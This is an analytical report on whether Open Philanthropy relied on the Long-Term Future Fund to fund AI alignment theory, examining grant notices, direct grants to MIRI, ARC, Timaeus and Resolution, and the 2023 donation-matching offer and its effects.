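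The fund did not routinely publish its rejections, so there may be no public record of theory proposals that Bergal turned down. But if she had been limiting theory grants, their share should have risen after she left. She planned to leave by the end of October 2023, and Parikh was chair by the time of the next report, which also covered her last months. Theory's narrow share of payouts was slightly higher in that report, but only because of Wentworth's renewal.

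## What Open Philanthropy said it was paying for, and what it funded directly

Asya Bergal knew that the LTFF funded theorists, and Open Philanthropy left the fund largely free to do so. But Open Philanthropy was delegating theory only if it funded the LTFF partly to support that work. It published its reasons for funding the LTFF in a few short grant notices and one longer statement from 2023. Its direct grants to theorists are separate evidence, because a funder that had decided to stay out of theory would not have made them.

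### The grant notices

In its notice of the $7,783,000 award from February 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the regrants would help effective altruist projects by improving their access to "talent, capital, and knowledge". It placed the award under its work on growing the community of people who try to improve the long-run future. This description suits the EAIF, but it fits a stipend for a mathematician working alone only if her theorems count as knowledge for other projects.

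The wording changed a year later, when Open Philanthropy's notice of the February 2023 award gave each fund its own purpose. The LTFF's was to support "projects aimed at improving the long-term future". Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* has the same wording for May 2023, and Open Philanthropy used it again that December. This purpose covers alignment theory, but also pandemic preparedness, forecasting and AI governance.

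Open Philanthropy classified all four awards under community building. Good Ventures lists the May 2023 award under "Effective Giving and Careers" and a $3 million grant to the Centre for the Governance of AI from the same month under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so Open Philanthropy chose another category when an AI one was available. It also filed the 2025 operating grant under capacity building.

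The category probably reflects which team recommended the money as much as why, since Claire Zabel's team handled community growth. The notices are only two or three sentences long, and none mentions AI, let alone alignment theory, although AI risk was the LTFF's main concern. These omissions are therefore weak evidence that Open Philanthropy didn't care about alignment, or about alignment theory in particular.

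### Claire Zabel's reasons

Zabel gave fuller reasons in the summer of 2023, when Open Philanthropy was replacing its fixed grants with a matching offer. In her part of an EA Funds update, she warned readers not to take the match as a strong endorsement of the two funds. She said Open Philanthropy was offering it because the funds seemed to have reasonable processes and had supported projects that her colleagues often thought valuable "but didn't encounter ourselves". She also wanted to encourage different grant-makers "in the spaces we work in" to guard against blind spots, while saving money for the projects her own team thought best. She expected that without the match, the money would go to other grant-making in Open Philanthropy's longtermist portfolio.

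Zabel's reasons involve two services a fund can provide to a larger funder, and neither is covering a particular subject. Suppose the fund gives a mathematician $30,000 to work on a theory of agency.

If the larger funder is delegating reach, it trusts its own judgement but cannot find or process enough applications, so it pays the fund to make grants it would have made itself. It will be happy with the mathematician's stipend if its own staff would have approved the proposal, and unhappy with the fund if it regularly backs people they would have turned down.

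A funder that delegates judgement suspects that its own staff make mistakes they cannot see, so it wants the fund to make some grants that its staff would have rejected. The funder does not need to know which subjects its staff get wrong. If it knew, it could try to correct the mistakes directly.

A funder that delegates alignment theory to a fund must specifically want somebody to support it. The funder would object if the fund dropped theory and spent the money equally well on something else.

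Zabel's statement most clearly supports the idea that Open Philanthropy was paying for reach, since the projects seemed valuable to her own colleagues but they had no contact with the applicants. Her remark about blind spots supports the idea that it was also delegating judgement, though she weighed this against the need to save money for projects her team preferred. She did not mention theory or any other field of research, so her statement does not directly support the idea that Open Philanthropy delegated the subject.

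Zabel was explaining the match, which was meant to amplify the choices of donors outside Open Philanthropy, and her reasons for the earlier grants may have been somewhat different. But she based the offer on past experience with the funds, so she had probably valued their ability to find overlooked projects all along.

### Small grants and scarce staff

In the Long-Term Future Fund's September 2023 question session, a reader challenged Zabel's account by asking why Open Philanthropy didn't directly fund the excellent proposals that the LTFF could not afford. The reader reasoned that Open Philanthropy had presumably encountered these proposals by then, because the LTFF's chair worked there.

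The answers were mostly about staff time. One fund manager guessed, after a correction from Linchuan Zhang, that Open Philanthropy's longtermist community-building team made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff. The LTFF made about 250 with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff. The manager thought Open Philanthropy would need more people to take on the LTFF's applicants, since it was already slow to answer its own grantees. Zhang guessed that only one or two people there made alignment grants. Bergal, writing as abergal, confirmed that only one person worked full-time on technical AI safety grants. She also cautioned against concluding that a project was poor value because Open Philanthropy had not funded it.

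So even when someone at Open Philanthropy knew about a promising theorist, the organization might have had nobody free to investigate. "Didn't encounter" is therefore slightly misleading, but this strengthens the case that the LTFF was extending Open Philanthropy's reach.

The size of the grants supports the same conclusion. According to *A qualitative case for LTFF*, Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants tend to be in the high hundreds of thousands or low millions of dollars, which leaves out individuals who need less. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited technical proposals of many sizes, but still gave an expected range of $50,000 to $5 million. Of the 21 LTFF grants that meet the narrow rule for theory, 16 were for less than $50,000. Even with no opinion about theory, a large funder would have left most of these recipients to a smaller one.

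Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Open Philanthropy also ran a programme to help individuals move into work on AI risk. It had more difficulty reaching people who wanted a modest sum for research itself, for which it had no open call in 2023.

Timaeus, the startup that applies singular learning theory to alignment, shows how the division of labour could work. Linch said one purpose of the fund's early grants was to prepare applicants to seek larger grants from other funders. The LTFF gave Timaeus $100,000 in April 2024. Nine months later, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $1,557,000 for Timaeus's operating expenses, according to Good Ventures' *Timaeus*. Other small funders had also backed Timaeus early on, so the LTFF may not have brought it to Open Philanthropy's attention.

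There is less evidence that the fund served as a check on Open Philanthropy's judgement. Linch wrote that it supported plausible worldviews that were poorly represented among grant-makers, but added that its own worldview overlapped substantially with Open Philanthropy's. That overlap would have made the fund only a partial hedge against mistakes by Zabel's colleagues. The managers also disagreed about how hard they should try to be different.

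### No statement that the fund was covering theory

Nobody at Open Philanthropy, including its technical grant-makers, appears to have said publicly that it left alignment theory to the LTFF. Zabel and Bergal had the best opportunities to say so when they explained the relationship between the two organisations, but neither did. Peter Favaloro attributed the gaps in Open Philanthropy's technical portfolio to a shortage of staff and of projects ready for funding. He planned to address them by doing more grant-making in-house, and said in a comment for Open Philanthropy that he was setting up a larger team and planning an open call.

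Open Philanthropy also considered hiring its own specialist in theory. *New roles on my team*, a recruitment post for its technical AI safety team, apparently from autumn 2023, advertised a senior position for someone specialising in one subfield of AI safety research, such as interpretability or alignment theory. This suggests that Open Philanthropy was not content to leave theory to others, though the post mentioned alignment theory only as an example in a parenthesis. The post also appeared after Open Philanthropy had decided to end its fixed grants to the LTFF, so it is better evidence of its later plans than of its reasons in 2022.

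The two organisations planned something much closer to delegation for information security, which here includes protecting AI systems from theft. In 2023 EA Funds was preparing a programme to look for promising projects in that field. Linch wrote that Open Philanthropy would probably pay for the programme at first, so the money would have been intended for a specific subject. There is no record of a similar plan for theory.

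Outsiders do not seem to have known of any agreement about theory either. In a comment on *A qualitative case for LTFF* (late 2024), one reader suggested that Open Philanthropy should ideally handle most support for people early in their careers, leaving the LTFF to explore what Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund. The commenter presented this division of labour as a proposal and mentioned no existing one.

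Open Philanthropy doesn't publish all its internal memos, so an unpublished one could mention alignment theory as a reason to support the fund. Without such a memo, any public evidence that Open Philanthropy delegated theory to the fund has to come from its behaviour.

### Direct grants to theorists

Open Philanthropy gave far more to organisations that work on theory than could have reached theorists through the LTFF.

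| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 over three years |
| February 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 over two years |
| February 2020 | MIRI | $7,703,750 over two years |
| November 2022 | Alignment Research Center | $1,250,000 over two years |
| January 2025 | Timaeus | $1,557,000 |
| 2026 | Resolution | $108 million, plus up to $52 million |

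The grants up to January 2025 total $17.4 million. Open Philanthropy's proportional share of the LTFF's theory grants from January 2022 to April 2023 was at most $248,000 under the narrow rule and $565,000 under the wide one. Even if Open Philanthropy were credited with all the fund's theory spending up to spring 2024, the total would be only $1.9 million under the wide rule.

This comparison overstates direct funding for theory, because it counts everything an organisation received, while the LTFF's total includes only grants for particular kinds of work. MIRI and the Alignment Research Center could spend general support on work other than theory. Even if only a quarter of the $17.4 million went to theory, that would still be more than twice the fund's wide total.

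#### MIRI

In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, Open Philanthropy explains that it made its 2016 grant to MIRI despite strong reservations about MIRI's research agenda. It was not convinced that the approach was worth more than other directions, and its staff had difficulty evaluating the technical quality of the work. It still increased its support in 2017.

For the 2019 grant, Open Philanthropy named its Committee for Effective Altruism Support as the grant investigator. The money was for alignment research, a summer fellowship, workshops for computer scientists and internships. According to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the committee's combined judgements also set the size of the 2020 grant. So by then Open Philanthropy could decide how much to give theorists without involving the LTFF or relying on one grant-maker's opinion of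 their mathematics.

The 2020 grant was the largest MIRI had received. About $1.46 million of it came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who gave through Open Philanthropy. Together with the remaining money from 2019, the grant provided $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of the budget MIRI expected for 2020 and 2021. Funding on that scale shows that Open Philanthropy had not decided to abstain from alignment theory.

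#### The Alignment Research Center

The MIRI grants came before Open Philanthropy's money began to reach the LTFF's grantees, so they alone can't show whether it later withdrew from funding theory. In November 2022, in the middle of the period when it was helping to pay for the LTFF's theory grants, Open Philanthropy made its second grant of the year to the Alignment Research Center, which had run the contest on eliciting latent knowledge. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* reproduces the grant notice, which describes research on alignment techniques that could work in existing machine-learning systems and scale up to future ones.

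The $1.25 million was more than twice the total of all fifteen theory grants on the LTFF's first narrow list. Some of it may have supported the centre's other work, since the centre also had a team that worked on evaluations and safety standards for AI companies. In the same year, the LTFF paid $72,000 for the contest winners' retreat, so the centre received Open Philanthropy's money both directly and through the fund.

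When a forum user doubted that Open Philanthropy funded the centre, Luke Muehlhauser replied in *lukeprog's quick takes* that it had and would again, depending on factors such as how much more money the centre could use. The user then recalled that the centre had avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time because of conflicts of interest. A gap in Open Philanthropy's support for a theorist can therefore be the theorist's choice.

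#### The 2025 request for proposals

In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. It wrote that making superhuman systems safe seemed to require "a more principled theory" of how AI systems behave. But most of the 21 research areas it listed were experimental, and it admitted that the list favoured subjects its evaluators knew.

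Open Philanthropy was keen on some theoretical subjects and marked the estimation of rare misbehaviour as a favourite, especially for researchers with a strong background in theory. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. A theorist might instead work out how the model's internal signals vary from input to input, and use that to estimate how often they would reach values that cause the bad behaviour. Researchers can check such a method on events common enough to count directly.

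The study of inductive biases, the kinds of solution that training tends to favour, was not one of Open Philanthropy's favourite subjects, but it did not face a higher bar either. Open Philanthropy wrote in its guide to the research areas, *TAIS RFP*, that thorough experiments usually answer questions about today's language models better than mathematics does. It made an exception for questions that experiments cannot settle, such as what a model would do on every possible input. Theorists had to avoid assumptions that fail in realistic cases and check that real networks did not commonly violate their claims.

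Open Philanthropy was less keen on research into the nature of agency, which includes how to recognise an agent, which kinds of mind would keep the same goals after reflecting on them, and how an AI system's goals might be distinct from its beliefs. It said that it might support such work but would set a high bar, because the work's intellectual appeal had historically been "out of proportion to its tractability". It added that "we may lack the expertise" to tell useful proposals from misguided ones, and encouraged applicants with other ideas to choose a different area. Its staff knew the field, however, and the guide cites Vanessa Kosoy's account of her learning-theoretic agenda as an example of the kind of explanation they wanted.

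Most of the LTFF's narrow theory grants were for work on agency or closely related subjects. Open Philanthropy's direct theory grants after 2020 went to the Alignment Research Center and Timaeus, whose work is closer to existing neural networks. Open Philanthropy therefore still funded theory, but it may have largely avoided agent foundations after its last grant to MIRI in the table. If the LTFF covered a subject for Open Philanthropy, it was most likely agent foundations.

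#### Resolution

The largest grant in the table went to Sequent, the nonprofit whose launch Clark reported in June 2026 and which has since renamed itself Resolution. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on its hiring and computing needs. The base alone is about three times what the LTFF granted over its lifetime. The full amount is close to the 2025 total for Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team, which MATS's *Coefficient Giving* puts at more than $150 million.

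Resolution plans both theory and experiments, so not all of this money is for theory. But theory is central to its case for funding. In its launch announcement, Resolution wrote that when choosing which automated research to pursue, "a proof is worth a thousand experiments." It argues that AI systems can now make real progress on theoretical problems, and that researchers can check a proof more reliably than they can interpret an improved score on an experiment.

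A 2026 grant for automated mathematics is poor evidence of what Open Philanthropy thought about a lone theorist's stipend in 2022, when AI systems could not do such work. But the funder confirmed the grant only six weeks after the first conversation, which shows how quickly it could fund theory once it saw a large opportunity. The base also includes a small budget for Resolution to regrant to other alignment researchers. Coefficient Giving is therefore paying alignment specialists, many of them theorists, to choose some of the grants in their own field, which is closer to delegating grantmaking in a subject than anything it described when writing about the LTFF.

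### Could silence amount to delegation?

People often divide up work without writing it down. Suppose a newspaper editor who can't read German keeps renewing the contract of a critic who reviews German novels, among other books. She has never asked him to cover German fiction, but she knows that he does and that nobody on her staff could replace him. One could reasonably say that she has left the subject to him.

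A similar case could be made for tacit delegation to the LTFF. Open Philanthropy had found MIRI's research hard to evaluate since 2016, and in 2025 it still doubted its ability to judge work on agency. The LTFF had published its reasons for backing Kosoy and John Wentworth before the first large award, and its chair worked at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy then gave the fund money three more times, with few restrictions, while Zabel wrote about blind spots. The timing also fits, since the 2020 grant to MIRI covered two years and Open Philanthropy's money began to reach the LTFF's grantees in February 2022, just as that period ended.

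The timing is the weakest part of the argument. Open Philanthropy had been giving MIRI $4.38 million a year. The LTFF spent $550,000 on narrow theory in 16 months, and less than half of that came from Open Philanthropy, so if this funding replaced its support for MIRI, it replaced only a small fraction of it.

The doubts about expertise are more persuasive, but the people who expressed them in 2025 were inviting technical research proposals, while the LTFF grants came from the community growth budget. Delegating theory would have required someone who recommended those grants to connect the two. Bergal worked on both AI and community building, so she could have done this, but nothing she published shows that she did.

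Knowing about a grant and renewing the LTFF's funding also doesn't mean that Open Philanthropy delegated that kind of work to the fund. If it did, Open Philanthropy would also have delegated the prediction market, podcast and forecasting tournament that the LTFF paid for. A donor who gives unrestricted money to an organisation accepts its choices as a package and need not have a view on each one. Open Philanthropy supported MIRI while doubting its central research agenda, and Muehlhauser has said that a decision to fund someone doesn't mean endorsing everything about their plans.

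Tacit delegation is more plausible for theory than for most of the fund's other subjects, since Open Philanthropy never said it was unable to judge podcasts, for example. But theory in the narrow sense was only about 5% of the fund's spending, so Open Philanthropy's decision to keep funding the LTFF reveals little about how much it valued theory. Both of Zabel's reasons, finding overlooked projects and guarding against blind spots, would have applied equally well if the LTFF had spent that 5% on unusual experiments by unknown researchers.

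## The 2023 matching offer: terms, take-up and effect

In August 2023 Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed contributions to the LTFF and the EAIF with an offer to match other people's donations. The funds' managers still chose the grants, but the amount Open Philanthropy contributed now depended on how much other donors gave.

### The terms

EA Funds announced the offer on 2 August. For every $1 that others gave to either fund over the next six months, Open Philanthropy would add $2, up to $3.5 million per fund. A fund that raised $1.75 million from other donors would therefore receive the full match, for a total of $5.25 million, and further donations would not be matched.

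Open Philanthropy would not match gifts from anyone who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year in total, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk in general. Claire Zabel explained to EA Funds that matching such gifts might make the funds more dependent on "current major donors". The second limit applied however small the gift to the funds, and it may have ruled out Jaan Tallinn, the LTFF's largest recorded donor apart from Open Philanthropy, though the announcement named nobody. A rich individual below both limits still qualified.

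The funds also had to keep operating broadly as before. EA Funds did not publish the detailed conditions, but it expected to meet them and promised to tell donors if that changed. The funds could still act outside the conditions, but Open Philanthropy would not automatically match donations for that work.

Open Philanthropy promised nothing beyond the six months. It might continue funding, plausibly at a lower rate because EA Funds would by then have had time to find other supporters.

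### Why the two organisations separated

Until November 2022, the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, was another large funder of projects concerned with the long-term future. The exchange then collapsed and the fund shut down, which left Open Philanthropy more dominant. Caleb Parikh wrote in the EA Funds announcement that he and Open Philanthropy had since become keener on a grant-maker visibly independent of it. Open Philanthropy's staff had approached him earlier in 2023 with proposals to achieve this.

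Both sides hoped that small and medium-sized projects would rely less on a single funder, and that people would then feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. They also wanted to reduce the risk that one organisation's actions would harm the other. Linch wrote more bluntly that Open Philanthropy wanted fewer entanglements partly to protect its reputation.

Max Daniel stepped down as the EAIF's chair on the day of the announcement, and Asya Bergal planned to step down as the LTFF's chair in October. EA Funds thought it unlikely that anyone working at Open Philanthropy would chair a fund again, but said this was not a firm commitment. Parikh also stopped his regular meetings with Zabel. He would meet a different board member of Effective Ventures, the funds' parent charity, who did not work at Open Philanthropy.

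Parikh had warned that hiring would be hard, and replacing the chairs did take longer than removing them. He was still the LTFF's interim chair in spring 2024. By then EA Funds was also preparing to leave Effective Ventures, which would end its formal tie to the board Zabel sat on.

Open Philanthropy kept some influence after the formal changes. The LTFF's spending target of $1 million a month was based on a funding bar that Bergal had estimated while she worked for both organisations. EA Funds based the EAIF's target on how much of the fund's past spending would have met Open Philanthropy's bar for community building. Open Philanthropy also continued to pay some operating expenses. When a reader asked how the funds would add new perspectives, Parikh replied that they would make the grants they thought most cost-effective. They expected to differ from Open Philanthropy on some grants but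 would not set out to oppose its perspectives.

The change may have had a less flattering reason. Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy had recently raised its bar for work on the long-term future, and suggested that the funds might no longer meet it. In that case, the match would have been a kind of parting gift. Zabel's warning not to read it as a strong endorsement fits that interpretation. But Open Philanthropy is unlikely to have risked up to $7 million on funds whose grants it thought were bad, so it more likely thought somewhat less of the funds than before, rather than having lost confidence in them.

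### How much the fund could expect

The LTFF had been receiving about $120,000 a month from the public. At that rate it would raise $720,000 in six months, and Open Philanthropy would add $1.44 million. The total of $2.16 million would come to $360,000 a month, little more than a third of what the managers thought they could spend well.

That left a gap of $3.84 million. EA Funds divided it by three, since each donated dollar would become $3, and asked for about $1.27 million in extra donations. But Open Philanthropy's match was limited to $3.5 million. The extra money would have brought public donations to $2.0 million, which would have cost $4.0 million to match in full. The LTFF would therefore have ended up with $5.5 million instead of the $6 million it wanted. To reach $6 million, it needed $2.5 million from the public, $1.78 million more than it expected.

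The EAIF, by contrast, needed $1.6 million in all to reach its target. That would have drawn $3.2 million from Open Philanthropy, just under the limit.

Four weeks later Linch published a corrected target that also included $200,000 for the LTFF's share of operating costs, bringing the fund's needs to $6.2 million. If Open Philanthropy gave its maximum of $3.5 million, other donors would have to supply $2.7 million.

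| Other donors give the LTFF | Open Philanthropy adds | Total per month over six months | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.72 million (expected in August) | $1.44 million | $360,000 | 67% |
| $1.75 million (match exhausted) | $3.5 million | $875,000 | 67% |
| $2.0 million (first target) | $3.5 million | $917,000 | 64% |
| $2.7 million (corrected target) | $3.5 million | $1,033,000 | 56% |
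| $5.25 million | $3.5 million | $1,458,000 | 40% |

Other donors would have had to give $5.25 million, almost twice the corrected target, to bring Open Philanthropy's share of the LTFF's new money back down to its 2022 level of 40%. Even if they had met the target in full, Open Philanthropy would have supplied more than half of this money. At the EAIF, by contrast, a two-thirds share was a clear reduction from 84% in 2022.

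### How the match filled

By 13 September the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, counting money in the bank and promises that Linch called "extremely credible". At the earlier rate, it would have raised less than $200,000 in those six weeks. Open Philanthropy's match brought the total to $3.3 million, or $550,000 a month.

Linch thought that regular donors had probably given some of this money earlier than they otherwise would have, because the need was urgent. The fund managers had encouraged them to do so. Oliver Habryka expected larger funders to step in by December. He thought that the next $1.3 million the fund received, of which donors would have to supply only $430,000, would pay for some of the best opportunities he had seen as a grant-maker. Many of these came from participants in the SERI MATS mentoring programme who wanted to continue their research and could not wait long for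 an answer. He was unsure how valuable funding beyond roughly $2 million would be.

According to another estimate from inside EA Funds, $100 given immediately was worth as much as $140 given three months later, or about $350 given after the match had ended. Most of the $350 comes from the match, which turned $100 into $300. The rest reflects the harm of making good applicants wait.

Donations slowed after the first rush, and the LTFF took until about 21 December to raise the last $650,000 needed to use up the match. Its public tally on that date was $3.34 million of the $3.5 million, but Linchuan Zhang understood that gifts not yet entered would cover the difference. Zhang and colleagues later confirmed that donors had filled the match.

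The EAIF had claimed only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million by then. Zhang suggested that donors indifferent between the two funds give to the EAIF, because donations to it would still be matched until the end of January. In its report on grants up to March 2024, the EAIF counted about $1 million of matched donations, which implies that Open Philanthropy contributed about $2 million and that roughly $1.5 million of the offer went unclaimed.

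### Was the December 2023 award the payment?

The matching payment was probably the $5,026,513 award that Good Ventures dates to December 2023, although Open Philanthropy described that award in much the same words as its fixed grants and did not mention the match.

The amount fits well with the $4.8 million due to the two funds in late December, leaving about $227,000 for operating expenses. That remainder is a reasonable size, since an earlier award of $3,150,000 included $150,000 for operating expenses, according to Good Ventures.

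The award fits the final totals less well. If the EAIF eventually earned $2 million, the two matches came to about $5.5 million, nearly half a million more than the whole award, even before operating costs. Open Philanthropy could not have known the EAIF's final figure in December, because the offer still had more than a month to run. It may have paid what it owed at the time and settled the rest later, or the EAIF may have rounded its figures up. No later published award for regranting accounts for the difference.

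The December award most likely paid for the LTFF's whole match and most of the EAIF's. EA Funds had announced that the match would replace fixed grants, and if the award had been another fixed grant on top of the match, the match itself, some $5 million, would have no published award. The LTFF's $3.5 million doesn't depend on this inference, since the fund's managers reported separately that the match was full.

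### Fewer grants, then a lower bar

The fund was running out of cash before the offer began. Its funding bar had been rising since late 2022 and peaked around September 2023. The uncertainty kept some applicants waiting. One who had applied at the end of April wrote that four months and two emails later they had still had no reply.

Zhang and colleagues reported that from May 2023 to March 2024 the fund accepted 159 of 825 applications, or 19.3%. In the previous 16 months it had accepted 37.4%, according to Bergal and colleagues. At the old rate it would have accepted about 150 more.

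Among applications the fund fully evaluated, the acceptance rate fell from 50.0% to 23.7%. An increase in hopeless applications did not cause this fall. The fund turned away 19% of applications without a full evaluation, compared with about 25% in the earlier period, and it received about 75 applications a month, close to the 69 a month of 2022. The higher bar must explain most of the fall, unless the quality of serious applications suddenly dropped.

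The match caused only part of this, because the 11 months include three before the announcement and public donations had already fallen. But the end of guaranteed grants added to the uncertainty, since the fund could not count on Open Philanthropy's money until other donors had given theirs. A fixed grant of $3.5 million in August would have let the managers approve some of the proposals they were holding back.

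The fund lowered its bar for grants once the money came in. The 13 September total was already enough for every project the fund would support on a six-month budget of $1 million, and for about half of the additional projects it would support on $5 million. By spring 2024 the bar was back to around its early 2023 level. Zhang therefore told donors to read the fund's November list of ten fictional, narrowly rejected proposals as a list of grants it would now narrowly accept. Two of the ten leaned towards theory, so the lower bar probably helped some theorists whom the fund would have rejected in the autumn.

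But the fund did not return to its former size. Its payouts for the 11 months averaged about $490,000 a month, less than half its target. The EAIF was no longer limited by money. It had about $2.3 million in reserve but paid out only $1.39 million in nine and a half months, while it reconsidered what kinds of project it should support.

The LTFF also became stricter about funding mechanistic interpretability. Its managers thought other funders and employers now supported this work well, partly because of advances LTFF grantees had helped to make, and they hoped a higher standard would encourage technical research on other subjects. This could benefit theory, but also experimental work outside interpretability. Zhang and his colleagues called the change mild to moderate and gave no sign that Open Philanthropy had asked for it. A larger funder might want an intermediary to adjust its grants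 in this way to gaps it sees in the field.

### Who decided how much Open Philanthropy gave?

Open Philanthropy had previously evaluated the LTFF and chosen how much to give it, but under the matching offer it would have given nothing if nobody else had donated. This appeared to let other donors decide how much the LTFF should receive, in line with Zabel's stated aim of amplifying their choices.

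That weakens the case that Open Philanthropy was using the fund to cover theory, because it would be strange for a foundation that relied on an intermediary for a subject to let that coverage depend on public donations in one autumn. The EAIF left $1.5 million of its match unclaimed, so the risk of a shortfall was real. Donors also could not reserve the match for theory. Narrow theory made up about 5% of the LTFF's spending, so a donor who gave $1 to support its theorists would have added about 15 cents to theory, including 10 cents from Open Philanthropy, and $2.85 to everything else.

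In the LTFF's case, though, donors raised the $1.75 million needed for the full match, and Open Philanthropy gave exactly the maximum it had set. Once it was clear that donors would exhaust the match, no single gift changed how much Open Philanthropy would give. A donor who gave $1,000 in September drew $2,000 in matching money that other donations would probably have drawn by the end of January. In that case, the gift added only $1,000 to the fund, despite the advertised rate.

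In *FarmKind's Illusory Offer*, jefftk (2024) argued that donation matches mislead donors about their impact, and wished that effective altruist organisations would stop setting them up. He was criticising FarmKind, a platform that raises money for farmed animals. It offered bonuses to people who split their gifts between a favourite charity and an animal charity, although the bonus money would have gone to charity anyway.

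The LTFF's donors had better information. Zabel had told them that Open Philanthropy would otherwise probably spend the matching money on its other work on the long-term future. So a dollar that triggered the match did not create $2 of new giving. It moved $2 from Open Philanthropy's other projects to the LTFF, and how much good that did depends on how the two compare. If a dollar spent on the other projects does a fraction *r* as much good as a dollar at the LTFF, the donor's gift is worth

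1 + 2(1 − *r*)

dollars to the LTFF. A donor who thought the other projects 90% as good got the equivalent of $1.20 for each dollar. One who thought them only 10% as good got $2.80. People who admired the LTFF because it differed from Open Philanthropy therefore had the most to gain from the match, at least until it was clear that it would fill. In the debate that followed the article on FarmKind, one critic of matching said he would have preferred a fixed parting grant, which would have spared donors this reasoning.

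Open Philanthropy's support for the LTFF did not fall in dollar terms in 2023. Its $3.5 million came to $583,000 a month over the six months of the offer, compared with $330,000 to $450,000 a month in 2022. However, Open Philanthropy had promised nothing more, and if the money had to last a full year, the monthly rate would have been below that of 2022. The $3.5 million equalled 65% of everything the fund paid out from May 2023 to March 2024, though the fund would have spent some of it later. Open Philanthropy supplied two thirds of the matched money, compared with 40% to 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022, so its pro rata share of any theory grant made with matched money was larger than before.

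The managers may also have had more freedom with this money. One of them later wrote that Open Philanthropy's earlier funding had often depended on specific grants, or classes of grants, that it found exciting. The LTFF wanted money it could spend even on projects that Open Philanthropy thought were bad. Open Philanthropy liked the idea of a more independent fund but was reluctant to give it a large sum without some check. They compromised on a match, which used other donors' willingness to give as the check. The match also fixed Open Philanthropy's share in advance, so other donors had less reason to wait for it to fill the gap.

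This account is hard to reconcile with EA Funds' statement that Open Philanthropy's grants had come with minimal restrictions. Both could be true if the award letters left the managers free to choose grants but Open Philanthropy had based the size of its offer on grants it liked. The fund would then have had formal authority over money it received largely for making choices its donor approved of. The manager was not closely involved in fundraising and presented this as a personal view, so it should not outweigh the official statement. The manager also did not say which classes of grant had excited Open Philanthropy. If theory had been among them, that would be the best evidence yet of delegation, or even commissioning, but there is no sign of that in the account.

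Open Philanthropy offered the match on the condition that the LTFF keep operating broadly as it had. The fund had backed theorists since before Open Philanthropy paid for any of its grants, so their work was part of what Open Philanthropy was paying to continue. Abandoning AI risk altogether would surely have broken the condition, but the fund could probably have dropped narrow theory, a twentieth of its spending, and kept the match.

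## Theory funding after Open Philanthropy's regular grants ended

The match expired at the end of January 2024, and Open Philanthropy's last published award for the LTFF's grants dates from December 2023. Its later decisions can indicate why it had been giving. If it had relied on the fund to cover alignment theory, it would have wanted to renew the arrangement, replace it or fund the same kind of work itself. It would have done none of these if it had decided against theory.

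Incidental support is harder to test because it doesn't imply that theory funding would either continue or stop. A foundation that had been paying to find overlooked applicants would look for another way to do so, which might or might not benefit theorists. A complete stop in theory funding would therefore be evidence against delegation, while continued funding would be evidence only against abstention.

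Even if Open Philanthropy stopped funding theory completely, its reasons would be unclear, since a funder that wanted theory covered could leave once others were funding it. One new funder was the Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to UK AISI, the project and its partners had £27 million for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The £27 million total is roughly what the LTFF granted over its lifetime. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and has announced its first 60 grantees. However, many of the LTFF's theorists worked alone, and a programme that draws its applicants from institutions may not have suited them.

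Peter Favaloro was also building a larger technical team at Open Philanthropy, and a funder with more staff can take back work it used to leave to others. A funder can also start supporting theory for reasons that did not exist in 2022, such as AI systems that can prove theorems. Open Philanthropy had ended the fixed grants partly to make the LTFF more independent, which it might have wanted regardless of how much it valued the fund's theorists.

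### The fund's income after the match

The LTFF still had money at the start of April 2024. It had about $1 million in reserve the previous July and then received $5.25 million through the match. If it spent its average of $490,000 a month from July to March, it had about $1.9 million left, not counting any donations outside the match. Open Philanthropy had supplied two thirds of the matched money, or about $1.2 million of that remainder.

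The fund's final balance is also roughly known. When the fund closed in August 2026, its managers kept control of up to three quarters of the remaining money and gave the rest to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The successor reported a seed grant of about $1 million, and the managers planned to spend about $2 million through a new grant-making platform, Lightcone Commons. The balance was about $2.7 million if the $2 million was exactly three quarters of it, or about $4 million if the $1 million was exactly one quarter.

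The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives the best available estimate of spending in between, $3 million a year. Together these amounts imply how much the fund took in.

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Balance at the start of April 2024 | $1.9 million |
| Grants over the next 29 months, at $3 million a year | $7.3 million |
| Balance at closure | $2.7 million to $4 million |
| Implied income | $8.1 million to $9.4 million |

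The result could easily be wrong by a million dollars or more, but it is at least consistent with the fund's lifetime total of just under $35 million. The fund paid out $17.5 million of that between January 2022 and March 2024, and at least $3.5 million in 2020 and late 2021. That leaves at most $14 million to cover both the last 29 months and the grants made from 2017 to 2019 and earlier in 2021.

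The LTFF's estimated income of $8.1 million to $9.4 million is about $300,000 a month, two and a half times what EA Funds expected from the public in 2023. None of it came from a published Open Philanthropy award for regranting, whereas in 2022 Open Philanthropy supplied 40% to 45% of the fund's money. The foundation's grant for operating expenses in 2025 helped, but half of that grant equals less than 4% of the estimated income.

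Open Philanthropy did not renew the arrangement, which is some evidence against the view that it had delegated theory funding to the fund. But other donors kept the fund going, so Open Philanthropy could have valued the theory grants and still concluded that the fund no longer needed its money. The evidence would be stronger if the fund had been about to collapse, because a funder that depended on it for theory would then have had to act.

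### Theory grants in the last two years

From April 2024 until it closed, the fund gave about $350,000 to theory under the narrow rule, or about $780,000 under the wide rule, if theory kept the share of payouts it had from January 2022 to March 2024. The real amount could well be half or twice the projection, because one more renewal for John Wentworth at his last rate of $200,000 would make up more than half of the narrow figure.

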